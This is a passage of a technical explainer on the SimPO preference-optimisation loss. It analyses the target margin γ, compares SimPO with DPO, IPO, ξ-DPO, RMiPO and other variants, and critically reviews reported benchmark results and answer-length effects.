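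Precomputing saves little time in a single run with one pass through the data, because the reference model still has to process every response. It saves more when a developer trains for several epochs or tries several values of β on the same data, because the stored numbers can be reused. If the developer changes the reference model or generates new responses, the numbers have to be computed again, and SimPO keeps its full speed advantage.

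## What does the target margin do, and how is it chosen?

Written out in full, the SimPO loss over $N$ preference pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right] - \gamma\right).$$

The target margin γ is a positive constant that the developer sets before training. Meng and colleagues introduced it to ensure that the chosen response's reward exceeds the rejected one's by at least γ, but the loss doesn't enforce this minimum because γ only shifts a smooth sigmoid curve sideways.

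The example pair, with average log-likelihoods of −1.00 and −1.10, has a reward gap of 0.20 at β = 2. Adding a margin of γ = 1 raises the pair's loss from 0.598 to 1.171 and its weight in the gradient from 0.45 to 0.69.

| Reward gap | Loss, γ = 0 | Weight, γ = 0 | Loss, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.95 | 4.018 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.45 | 1.171 | 0.69 |
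| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

A pair that exactly reaches the target still has a weight of 0.5, and the weight decreases gradually beyond the target. The margin barely affects badly ranked pairs, whose weight is already close to 1. For well-separated pairs, it multiplies the weight by nearly $e^\gamma$, or 2.7 when γ = 1. The margin therefore mainly keeps the policy training on pairs it already ranks correctly.

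Meng and colleagues borrow the margin from classification, where training a model to separate two classes by a wider margin often makes it more accurate on new examples. They also note that statisticians call such a constant a "home advantage" in a Bradley–Terry model. The analogy is loose because the fixture list determines who plays at home before the match, whereas SimPO always gives the advantage to the response that lost. With a margin, the sigmoid's output is no longer a proper preference probability. For example, with equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each response only a 27% chance of beating the other, so the two chances don't add up to 100%.

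### The margin as a gap per token

The reward gap reaches γ when

$$a_w - a_l = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

γ/β is the required gap in average log-likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses, so a typical token in the chosen response must be $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ times as probable as one in the rejected response. The table applies this to the settings that Meng and colleagues published. The last row is their later Llama 3 run, in which a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the pairs.

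| Setting | β | γ | Required gap, γ/β | Token probability ratio | Weight of the example pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, stronger labels | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.88 |

The last row has the largest γ but the second-smallest required gap, so γ means little without β. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 when β is 2.0 to 2.5, but the values they chose for Mistral, 1.6 and 0.3, are above and below that range. These are also the highest and lowest values they tried, so the best settings for Mistral may be outside the range they searched.

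β also controls how sharply the weight changes around the target. As *AlphaPO* points out, a larger β brings the loss closer to a hinge loss, which drops to zero once a pair passes the threshold. Take a required gap of 0.30 and a pair that has reached 0.60. With β = 2 and γ = 0.6, the pair keeps a weight of 0.35. With β = 10 and γ = 3, the weight is only 0.05.

Developers have to tune γ and β together because both affect how much each pair influences training. β appears inside the sigmoid, so it changes the relative weights of the pairs and can change where training settles. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes β as a filter because a larger β removes well-separated pairs from training sooner and puts more weight on pairs with the wrong ranking. Liao and colleagues consider γ more important, arguing that it determines which pairs influence the outcome while β only rescales the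 gradient, but this leaves out β's effect on the relative weights.

### DPO has a different margin for every pair

Rearranging DPO's loss gives an expression much like SimPO's. For one pair,

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big] - \gamma_{\text{ref}}\Big),$$

$$\gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

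The first part now depends only on the policy, and the reference model determines a separate margin for each pair. In the earlier example of a DPO training step, the reference log-probabilities were −42 for the chosen response and −35 for the rejected one, so with β = 0.1 the margin is −0.7. The policy's log-probabilities were −40 and −38, so the first part is −0.2. Subtracting the margin gives a reward gap of 0.5, as before.

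Much of $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ compensates for length. If the 400-token and 200-token responses have reference log-probabilities of −400 and −220, the margin is −18 when the longer response is chosen and +18 when it is rejected. SimPO's length normalisation makes this compensation unnecessary.

The rest of $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ records which response the reference model found more probable per token, and SimPO's constant discards that information. For example, the SFT model's average log-probability per token might be 0.5 higher for the chosen response in one pair and 0.5 higher for the rejected response in another. Under length-normalised DPO, both pairs start with a reward gap of zero and the same weight. Under SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1, the first pair starts at the target margin with a weight of 0.5, while the second starts 1.0 per token short of it with a weight of 0.88.

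Wu and colleagues argue that the reference margin can be discarded because it is uninformative. They plotted $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$ during training and found that it fluctuated randomly, which suggests that the reference model's probabilities don't distinguish the better response from the worse one. *AlphaPO* likewise credits the constant margin with making SimPO more robust to noisy preference data. However, DPO uses the reference model as a baseline, not as a judge of quality, and a baseline can be useful even if it is unrelated to the labels.

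SimPO's γ is also not an average of the margins it replaces. Fan and colleagues measured the initial gaps between chosen and rejected responses in four datasets whose responses came from the model they were about to train. The median gap was zero in all four, so the starting model gave the chosen response a higher per-token probability only about half the time. A constant that summarised the reference model's margins would therefore be close to zero. SimPO's γ is positive, which adds a push towards wider separation that DPO doesn't have. Meng and colleagues found that adding this push to DPO didn't improve it.

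### What the margin adds to performance

Meng and colleagues tested the margin by retraining both Mistral models with γ = 0.

| Setting | Margin | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | γ = 1.6 | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| Base | γ = 0 | 16.8% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Instruct | γ = 0.3 | 32.1% | 34.8% | 21.0% |
| Instruct | γ = 0 | 30.9% | 34.2% | 20.5% |

Without the target margin, the Base model lost 4.7 points of LC win rate. The Instruct model lost 1.2, which is less than the standard deviation of its win rate, about 1.4 points. The required gap was only 0.12 in the Instruct setting, compared with 0.80 in the Base setting, so there was much less margin to remove. Meng and colleagues found a larger loss in both settings when they removed length normalisation.

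The SimPO paper also reports training Mistral Base with a range of target margins γ. As γ increased, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the LC win rate rose and then fell. The two measures can diverge because reward accuracy only measures how the policy ranks two existing responses, while the win rate depends on what the policy writes.

Larger margins also spread the rewards more widely and lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. Like DPO's loss, SimPO's can fall while both responses become less probable. According to *AlphaPO*, the lost probability goes to other text, which may be as good as the chosen response or much worse. A larger margin probably prolongs this process because it keeps the gradient weights high for longer. Meng and colleagues report that raising the margin helps at first but can eventually cause the model to degenerate.

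### Does the margin affect length?

The same γ applies whatever the lengths of the two responses, so it doesn't add a length term to the loss. It could still affect length indirectly. If the chosen responses tend to be longer, continuing to widen the reward gap may strengthen that tendency along with any others in the data.

Without a margin, SimPO may have written shorter answers in the Base setting, closer to DPO's length. Meng and colleagues don't report answer lengths for the runs without a margin, but the LC win rate in that setting was 2.5 points above the raw win rate, compared with 0.7 points with the margin. DPO and ORPO had similar differences of 2.6 and 2.5 points, and their answers averaged about 1,475 characters, compared with 1,868 for SimPO with the margin. In the Instruct setting, where the margin was small, removing it barely changed the difference between the two win rates.

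This is only an inference from scores that also depend on quality. If it is right, the margin γ caused some of SimPO's extra length in the Base setting while improving the LC win rate.

### IPO and ξ-DPO: aiming at a fixed gap

Meng and colleagues list the manual tuning of γ as a limitation of SimPO. They tried two values of β, six of γ and four learning rates, or 48 possible combinations for each model, compared with 12 for DPO. Later researchers have looked for ways to calculate the margin from the data or the policy.

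IPO, which Azar, Guo and colleagues proposed before SimPO, already had a fixed target. It keeps the reference model and minimises a squared error:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(|y_w|\,\delta_w - |y_l|\,\delta_l - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

Here $\delta_w$ and $\delta_l$ are again the mean log-ratios per token, so each product is a response's summed log-ratio. The constant τ sets the target. With τ = 0.1, the two log-ratios should differ by exactly 5, and the loss increases if the difference is larger or smaller. SimPO's loss instead keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO also sums over tokens, so a pair of long responses can reach the target with a smaller change per token than a pair of short ones.

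In Meng and colleagues' four main settings, IPO's LC win rates were about 8 to 12 points below SimPO's. On Mistral Base, for example, IPO scored 11.8% and SimPO 21.5%, and on Llama 3 Base, IPO scored 14.4% and SimPO 22.0%. The two losses differ in too many ways for these results to show which kind of target is better.

ξ-DPO combines a squared error like IPO's with SimPO's average log-likelihoods. Fan and colleagues first divide the difference between the averages by the size of their sum:

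$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad \ell_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - m)\big]^2.$$

The ratio $m$ always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out. For the example pair, $m$ is 0.10/2.10, or about 0.05. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so a pair that has passed the target ξ has almost no further influence. Without LeakyReLU, the squared error pulls such pairs back towards the target. Removing it lowered the LC win rate on Llama 3 with ArmoRM labels from 57.5% to 21.7%.

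To choose ξ, Fan and colleagues calculate $m$ for every pair before training and take a high percentile of the results. They use the 95th percentile for data that a strong reward model labelled and the 99.9th for data from a weaker one. They reason that a strong reward model can rank responses of similar quality, which produces "low-gap" pairs that need a gentler target.

| Model and labels | Percentile | ξ | SimPO LC win rate | ξ-DPO LC win rate |
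|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, weaker labels | 99.9th | 0.90 | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral Instruct, weaker labels | 99.9th | 0.45 | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, stronger labels | 95th | 0.35 | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct, stronger labels | 95th | 0.28 | 72.4% | 75.4% |

The SimPO scores are identical to those of Wu and colleagues, so they probably come from earlier runs. ξ-DPO and SimPO were almost equally accurate at writing database queries, a task with checkable answers, scoring 69.0% and 68.7% respectively.

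The choice of percentile can matter a great deal. On Llama 3 with stronger labels, any percentile from the 90th to the 95th gave an LC win rate above 56%, but the 99.9th gave 19.2% and repetitive text. The rule for choosing a percentile is also questionable, because the measured gaps don't match the labels "low-gap" and "high-gap". At the 95th percentile, $m$ was 0.23 for the supposedly high-gap Mistral data and 0.35 for the supposedly low-gap Llama 3 data. The rule may work for these four datasets even if its explanation is wrong.

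Fan and colleagues' evidence that γ affects the two kinds of data differently has a similar weakness. They trained Pythia 2.8B with SimPO and lowered γ from 6 to 1. On low-gap data the win rate rose from 3.2% to 49.5%, while on high-gap data it stayed between 30% and 32%. But β was 2 in the low-gap runs and 10 in the high-gap runs. At γ = 6, the required gap per token was therefore 3.0 for the low-gap data and 0.6 for the high-gap data. A gap of 3.0 requires the chosen response's tokens to be about 20 times as probable as the rejected response's, which could ruin a model on either kind of data.

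### Margins that adapt to each pair

RMiPO, from Liao and colleagues, calculates each pair's margin during training from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable a response becomes once the model sees the prompt:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y \mid x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}.$$

Subtracting $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ removes the advantage of stock phrases. If Δ is the chosen response's PMI minus the rejected response's, the margin is

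$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l) = 0.3 + 1.3\,e^{-\max(0,\Delta)}.$$

When the rejected response fits the prompt at least as well as the chosen one, the margin is 1.6. It falls to 0.78 at Δ = 1 and approaches 0.3 as Δ grows, so pairs that the policy separates poorly get a larger margin and more weight. The calculation requires no reference model, and training took 6.75 hours, compared with 6.17 for SimPO.

Liao and colleagues report higher LC win rates than SimPO's in all four of their settings. They also narrowed the range of possible margins, which showed how much of this gain comes from adapting the margin to each pair.

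| Range of the margin | Mistral Instruct, LC win rate | Llama 3 Instruct, LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 38.5% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 to 1.6 (standard) | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 37.4% | 48.3% |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 36.9% | 47.5% |
| SimPO, constant margin | 32.1% | 44.7% |

Wider ranges did better on both models, which suggests that adaptation helps. But the standard adaptive margin scored only 1.2 and 1.6 points higher than a nearly constant one, which varied between 1.0 and 1.2. The nearly constant margin beat the SimPO scores by 4.8 and 2.8 points. The SimPO scores match Meng and colleagues' published results, so differences in training data or evaluation could account for much of that lead.

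RMiPO's margin may also depend on length, because PMI is a sum over tokens and a long, relevant response can accumulate more of it than a short one. The margin would then tend to be small when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and large when it is shorter, which might encourage brevity. Liao and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so their results can't confirm this.

α-DPO, the method that Wu and colleagues propose in *AlphaDPO*, adapts the margin in nearly the opposite way. It adds α times a standardised version of DPO's reward gap to γ, so the margin grows for pairs that the policy has already separated more than the reference model did. According to Fan and colleagues' comparison, its LC win rates are 1.0 to 3.1 points above SimPO's. It also requires the reference model again, and in Liao and colleagues' tests it took about 10 hours to train. RMiPO gives larger margins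 to pairs that are hard to separate and α-DPO to pairs that the policy has learned to separate, yet both report gains over SimPO. The results therefore don't establish which pairs should have the larger margin.

*AlphaPO*, despite the similar name, leaves γ constant and changes the reward instead:

$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha\,a(x,y)}\right).$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's reward. For other values of α, the same difference in average log-likelihood can produce different reward gaps. With α = 1 and β = 2, average log-likelihoods of −1.00 and −1.10 give a gap of 0.57, while −0.10 and −0.20 give only 0.23. SimPO's gap is 0.20 in both cases. A constant γ is therefore harder to reach when both responses are very probable. *AlphaPO* reports relative improvements of about 7% to 10% over SimPO on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

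A good loss of this kind may not need a margin. SimPER, which Xiao, Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025, has neither β nor γ and maximises $e^{a_w} - e^{a_l}$, the difference between the two responses' typical token probabilities. When Fan and colleagues trained Mistral Instruct with it, the LC win rate was 24.3%, and they took this as evidence that the margin is important. Liao and colleagues report 37.8% for SimPER on the same model, well above SimPO's 32.1%. The two SimPER results differ by 13.5 points, far more than any improvement these papers attribute to a better margin.

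## Does SimPO outperform DPO, and are its answers shorter?

In 2024, Meng and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in every setting they tried, but SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four main settings. Researchers who later tuned both methods themselves found that, at their best, the two performed about equally well.

### The four main settings

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setting. The Base runs used UltraFeedback's existing pairs, which come from a mix of other models. The Instruct runs used pairs of the chat model's own answers, selected with PairRM, so the policy learned from text much like its own. They couldn't tell whether the released chat models had already been through RLHF, but call them SFT models for simplicity, and the table below uses the same label.

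The SimPO paper compares SimPO with DPO and seven other losses. Each loss was tuned over the same four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and over its own constants, which for DPO meant β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. On Llama 3 Base, all methods used the sampling temperature that worked best for DPO out of five tried, so any advantage from this choice would go to DPO.

SimPO's hyperparameter search was four times as large as DPO's (48 combinations against 12), but this alone can't explain much of the gap between their scores. Suppose Meng and colleagues had run every combination and picked the winners on AlpacaEval itself, and that the runs differed only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The best of 48 would then beat the best of 12 by only about 0.7 points on average.

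| Setting | Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average AlpacaEval 2 answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | SFT | 8.4% | 6.2% | 914 |
| | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 1,477 |
| | SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 1,868 |
| Mistral Instruct | SFT | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 |
| | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 |
| Llama 3 Base | SFT | 6.2% | 4.6% | 1,082 |
| | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 1,585 |
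| | SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | SFT | 26.0% | 25.3% | 1,920 |
| | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 1,883 |
| | SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1,825 |

SimPO leads DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points of LC win rate, and leads the best of the other losses in each setting by 3.6 to 4.8 points. These gaps are two to four times the sampling error of a difference between two such win rates, so they are probably real for these particular trained models.

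SimPO did worse than DPO on length for three of the four models. Its answers were 26% longer than DPO's on Mistral Base, 21% longer on Mistral Instruct and 13% longer on Llama 3 Base, but 3% shorter on Llama 3 Instruct. Both methods made the Base models' answers much longer, and SimPO roughly doubled the length of Mistral Base's answers.

### The claim of minimal length exploitation

Meng and colleagues nevertheless list "minimal length exploitation" among SimPO's main properties. The table they cite for this includes DPO only for Llama 3 Instruct, the setting where SimPO's answers are shorter. In an appendix, they acknowledge the 26% increase and add that SimPO's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts were only about 5% longer than DPO's. But in their detailed Arena-Hard results, the average increase is 9%. SimPO's answers were 11%, 4% and 25% longer in the first three settings and 5% shorter in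 the fourth.

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* emphasizes the claim that SimPO's length-controlled (LC) win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. This is wrong for Mistral Instruct, where the LC win rate is 32.1% and the raw win rate is 34.8%.

The comparison is also a poor test of whether SimPO exploits length more than DPO. The length correction adjusts each model to the length of GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answers, so it raises the score of a model whose answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, even if they are far longer than they were before training. In the detailed results for the four settings, the LC win rate is higher than the raw win rate for every model whose answers averaged up to 1,927 characters, and equal or lower for every model from 1,977 characters upwards. DPO's LC win rate exceeds its raw win rate in all four settings, by 1.9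 to 2.7 points. For SimPO the differences are 0.7, −2.7, 1.7 and 4.2 points, so by this measure DPO exploited length less than SimPO in three of the four settings.

### Higher LC win rates with longer answers

If SimPO's extra length explained its whole advantage, the length correction should have removed the lead. It removed part of it:

| Setting | SimPO's lead over DPO, raw win rate | SimPO's lead over DPO, LC win rate |
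|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Mistral Instruct | 9.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Llama 3 Base | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |

Correcting for length removed about a quarter of SimPO's lead on Mistral Base, almost half on Mistral Instruct and a fifth on Llama 3 Base. On Llama 3 Instruct, where SimPO's answers were shorter, the lead grew. So the judge's preference for SimPO's answers seems to depend on more than their length, to the extent that the regression can separate a model's verbosity from its quality.

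That falls well short of showing that SimPO's answers are a better use of a reader's time, since the reader gets them at full length. Meng and colleagues could have tested the claim more directly by asking the SimPO model to write as briefly as the DPO model and then comparing the two, but they didn't.

Some of the remaining lead could come from formatting, which AlpacaEval's correction doesn't adjust for. To illustrate SimPO's strengths, Meng and colleagues print two answers from Mistral Base models to a question about how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or just being polite. The DPO model gives six numbered points. The SimPO model makes much the same points but groups them under three headings, "Engagement", "Content and depth" and "Follow-up actions". Meng and colleagues find this answer easier to read, as many people would, but one pair of answers can't show how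 often SimPO's lead depends on this kind of structure.

### Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Arena-Hard is harder to interpret because the version that Meng and colleagues used doesn't correct for length at all.

| Setting | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead | SimPO's answer length compared with DPO's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Base | 15.9% | 23.4% | 7.5 points | +25% |
| Mistral Base | 10.4% | 16.6% | 6.2 points | +11% |
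| Mistral Instruct | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 points | +4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 32.6% | 33.8% | 1.2 points | −5% |

SimPO's lead over DPO shrinks as the extra length of its answers shrinks. With only four settings, this could be a coincidence, and the smallest lead is also on the strongest starting model, which may have less room to improve. But in the one setting where SimPO's answers were shorter, the lead is well within the margin of error. Meng and colleagues also suspect that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers. CPO beat SimPO on Mistral Instruct, 22.6% to 21.0%, and they point out that CPO's answers are much longer.

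Meng and colleagues also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on which a judge grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10. With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO and DPO got identical scores in all four settings (7.3, 7.6, 7.7 and 8.0). With GPT-4 Turbo, SimPO was ahead by 0.1 to 0.3 in three settings and tied in the fourth. Meng and colleagues consider MT-Bench too small and its grading too coarse to separate the methods. That is plausible, since most of the nine loss functions score within a few tenths of each other, but it means the evidence for SimPO's advantage depends on pairwise comparisons judged by an OpenAI model.

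### Llama 3 with a stronger reward model

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 Instruct experiment using ArmoRM instead of PairRM to choose the best and worst answers.

| Labels | Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average AlpacaEval 2 answer (characters) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 1,883 | 32.6% |
| PairRM | SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 1,825 | 33.8% |
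| ArmoRM | DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 2,000 | 35.2% |
| ArmoRM | SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 1,777 | 36.5% |

Better labels from a new reward model raised the LC win rate more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. The new labels added 7.9 points to DPO and 9.0 to SimPO, while switching to SimPO added 4.4 points with the old labels and 5.5 with the new ones. DPO with the new labels therefore scored higher than SimPO with the old ones.

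This run is also the best evidence that SimPO can be less verbose than DPO. The two have the same raw win rate, but SimPO's answers are 11% shorter on AlpacaEval and 13% shorter on Arena-Hard. SimPO's lead in LC win rate therefore comes entirely from its shorter answers. Meng and colleagues conclude that the differences between methods shrink when the starting model and the preference data are strong, but that SimPO keeps an advantage because its answers are shorter.

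The tuning was less even than in the main experiments. SimPO used β = 10 and γ = 3, both far outside the ranges that Meng and colleagues had listed for it, while their published range for DPO stops at β = 0.1. SimPO's result also depends heavily on the learning rate:

| SimPO's learning rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% |

At either of the lower rates, SimPO would have scored below DPO's 48.2%. The high rate made the released model worse at mathematics and general knowledge, so SimPO leads DPO on chat benchmarks but not in overall ability.

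### Gemma 2 and Chatbot Arena

Meng and colleagues got their highest scores in September 2024 with Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model from Google. They built the training data as before, with up to five answers per prompt, labeled by ArmoRM. The original model's LC win rate was 51.1%. DPO raised it to 67.8% and SimPO to 72.4%.

With Gemma, SimPO was far less sensitive to the learning rate. Its length-controlled win rate stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% at three learning rates, always above DPO's. On Arena-Hard the two methods were level: DPO scored 58.9%, and SimPO scored between 58.3% and 59.1%. SimPO's answers averaged 1,833 characters on AlpacaEval, compared with 1,571 for the original Gemma, so training made them 17% longer.

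The SimPO version of Gemma 2 9B ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena as of 16 September 2024, while the original ranked 36th. No other model with fewer than 10 billion parameters ranked higher than the SimPO version. This result is valuable because it relies on human votes rather than a language model's judgment. Users preferred Gemma 2 after SimPO training, but we can't tell whether DPO would have done as well, because no DPO version was entered. People also tend to vote for longer answers, and the SimPO model's answers were longer than the original's on AlpacaEval.

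The model ranks much higher on AlpacaEval than in Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval, its LC win rate of 72.4% was 17 points above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and 32 points above Claude 3 Opus. In Chatbot Arena, 24 models ranked above it. For a small model, this gap probably means that it learned to write answers with qualities that AlpacaEval's judge rewards but that matter less to people. The same may also be true of the DPO model, which scored 67.8%, so this is a reason to distrust very high AlpacaEval scores, whichever loss produced them.

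### A second set of results on the same data

Meng and colleagues released their preference data, and others have since trained on it. Fan and colleagues list scores for SimPO and DPO in the four Instruct settings. The SimPO scores probably come from earlier runs by Wu and colleagues. Most of the results differ from Meng and colleagues' own.

| Model and labels | DPO: LC / raw | SimPO: LC / raw | SimPO's lead: LC / raw |
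|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, PairRM | 20.3 / 17.9 | 30.2 / 32.1 | +9.9 / +14.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 40.2 / 38.1 | 43.8 / 38.0 | +3.6 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 51.9 / 50.8 | 55.6 / 49.6 | +3.7 / −1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 70.4 / 66.9 | 72.4 / 65.0 | +2.0 / −1.9 |

SimPO has the higher LC win rate in all four settings, but DPO has the higher raw win rate in three of them, once by only 0.1 points. This is probably because DPO's answers were longer in those three, as they were in Meng and colleagues' ArmoRM run, although the table doesn't include lengths. On the two stronger models, then, the case for SimPO depends on the length correction, and a reader who thinks the correction removes some real quality along with the padding has little reason to choose between the two methods.

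Mistral is the exception. SimPO leads DPO there by almost ten points, but DPO's score is suspiciously low. Meng and colleagues got 26.8% for DPO with the same loss, chat model and data, which is 6.5 points higher. That gap is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in their own Mistral Instruct results.

Liao and colleagues also report that SimPO clearly outperforms DPO on AlpacaEval, but their win rates for both methods are identical to those of Meng and colleagues, so they add no new evidence.

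Their other tests are more useful, because most have fixed correct answers and need no judge. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SimPO scored 46.9 against DPO's 51.8 on Mistral Instruct, and 65.0 against 67.6 on Llama 3 Instruct. On this evidence, a developer who cares mostly about exact instructions would choose DPO, even though AlpacaEval is also supposed to measure instruction following. SimPO beat DPO on both models in GPQA and MUSR, two tests of difficult reasoning. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, SimPO won by 5.5 points on Mistral and lost by 1.8 on Llama 3. Averaged over six tests, SimPO led by 1.1 points on Mistral and 0.2 on Llama 3.

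### Comparisons that tune both methods

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected to the common practice of comparing a carefully tuned new method with a baseline at its default settings. They ran a large search over settings for both SimPO and DPO, as part of a study that took about 86,000 GPU hours. They tried five values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, with the same choice of learning rates and number of epochs for both. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on preference data about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from a different dataset in the same domain. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers.

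| Best run of each method | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.60 | 1.64 |
| Wins against the SFT model | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Average answer (tokens) | 120 | 92 |

At their best, the two methods produced answers of almost the same quality. In a direct comparison, the reward model scored SimPO's answer higher 51.1% of the time and DPO's 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter, whereas Meng and colleagues found them to be longer than DPO's in three of their four main settings.

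The data probably account for much of this difference. Safe answers are often short, and Singhal and colleagues found that scores from a harmlessness reward model fell with length. Ahrabian and colleagues also cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which caps the measured length for every method. Their result shows that SimPO can shorten answers considerably when the preference data don't favor longer ones, but it doesn't predict what will happen with general chat data such as UltraFeedback.

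SimPO had a clearer advantage among runs with imperfect settings. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the run at the 75th percentile of each method's search, which beat three quarters of the others. DPO's answer now won only 44.3% of the time against SimPO's. Many of the DPO runs had learned little beyond the SFT model. SimPO's answers remained the shortest, but the gap in length narrowed as worse runs were included. For a developer who can do only a few runs, this robustness may matter more than the best possible score.

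Liao and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the settings on Mistral Base and scored the results with MT-Bench. DPO did reasonably well at β = 0.01 but much worse at other values, sometimes falling below the SFT model. SimPO improved on the SFT model as they varied either β or γ. A comparison that leaves DPO at the usual β of 0.1 may therefore overstate SimPO's advantage.

The most direct challenge to SimPO's lead is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, in which Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) report that "after tuning, all methods perform similarly or worse than DPO". They compared DPO, SimPO and six other losses using the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training with at least six values of β and four learning rates. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the experiment on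 Mistral 7B.

In these experiments, losses that compare the two responses with each other did better than losses that separately push the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO are all in the better group, because they depend on the gap between the two scores. The choice of score, such as a log-ratio against a reference model or the odds of a response under the policy alone, mattered much less. This suggests that replacing DPO's log-ratio with SimPO's average log-likelihood should not change the results much.

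This result conflicts with Meng and colleagues' results more sharply than Ahrabian and colleagues' findings do, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used such a similar set-up to Meng and colleagues. Both groups trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and both used AlpacaEval's LC win rate and Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues found SimPO's largest lead in LC win rate, 6.4 points, on Mistral 7B Base.

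The two groups' learning rates cover the same range, so the search over β is the more likely explanation. Meng and colleagues tried three values for DPO, the smallest of which was 0.01. They observed that a smaller β can improve AlpacaEval scores on Mistral Base, and Liao and colleagues found the same pattern on MT-Bench, so DPO's best β may have been below 0.01. If so, Meng and colleagues underestimated DPO, though their comparison was fair by the standards of 2024, when few papers tuned their baselines as thoroughly.

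Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the losses differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model, and that the differences largely disappeared on very easy or very hard tasks. This is another reason why studies may disagree even when everyone tunes carefully. A method's lead with one model and dataset is therefore weak evidence of its lead with another.

### Results on newer models

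Papers from 2026 still use SimPO as a baseline, but many use the same models as in 2024. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Fan and colleagues trained those two and Gemma 2 9B. The only models from 2025 in these comparisons are Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, which Afanasyev and Iov (2026) trained along with Llama 3.2 3B in *SLIME*.

They split UltraFeedback into one third for supervised fine-tuning and two thirds for preference training. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of most of the model's weights. The usual Arena-Hard baseline was too strong for models of this size, so they compared the answers with those of Gemma 3's own 4B chat version. These scores are not comparable with the Arena-Hard results above.

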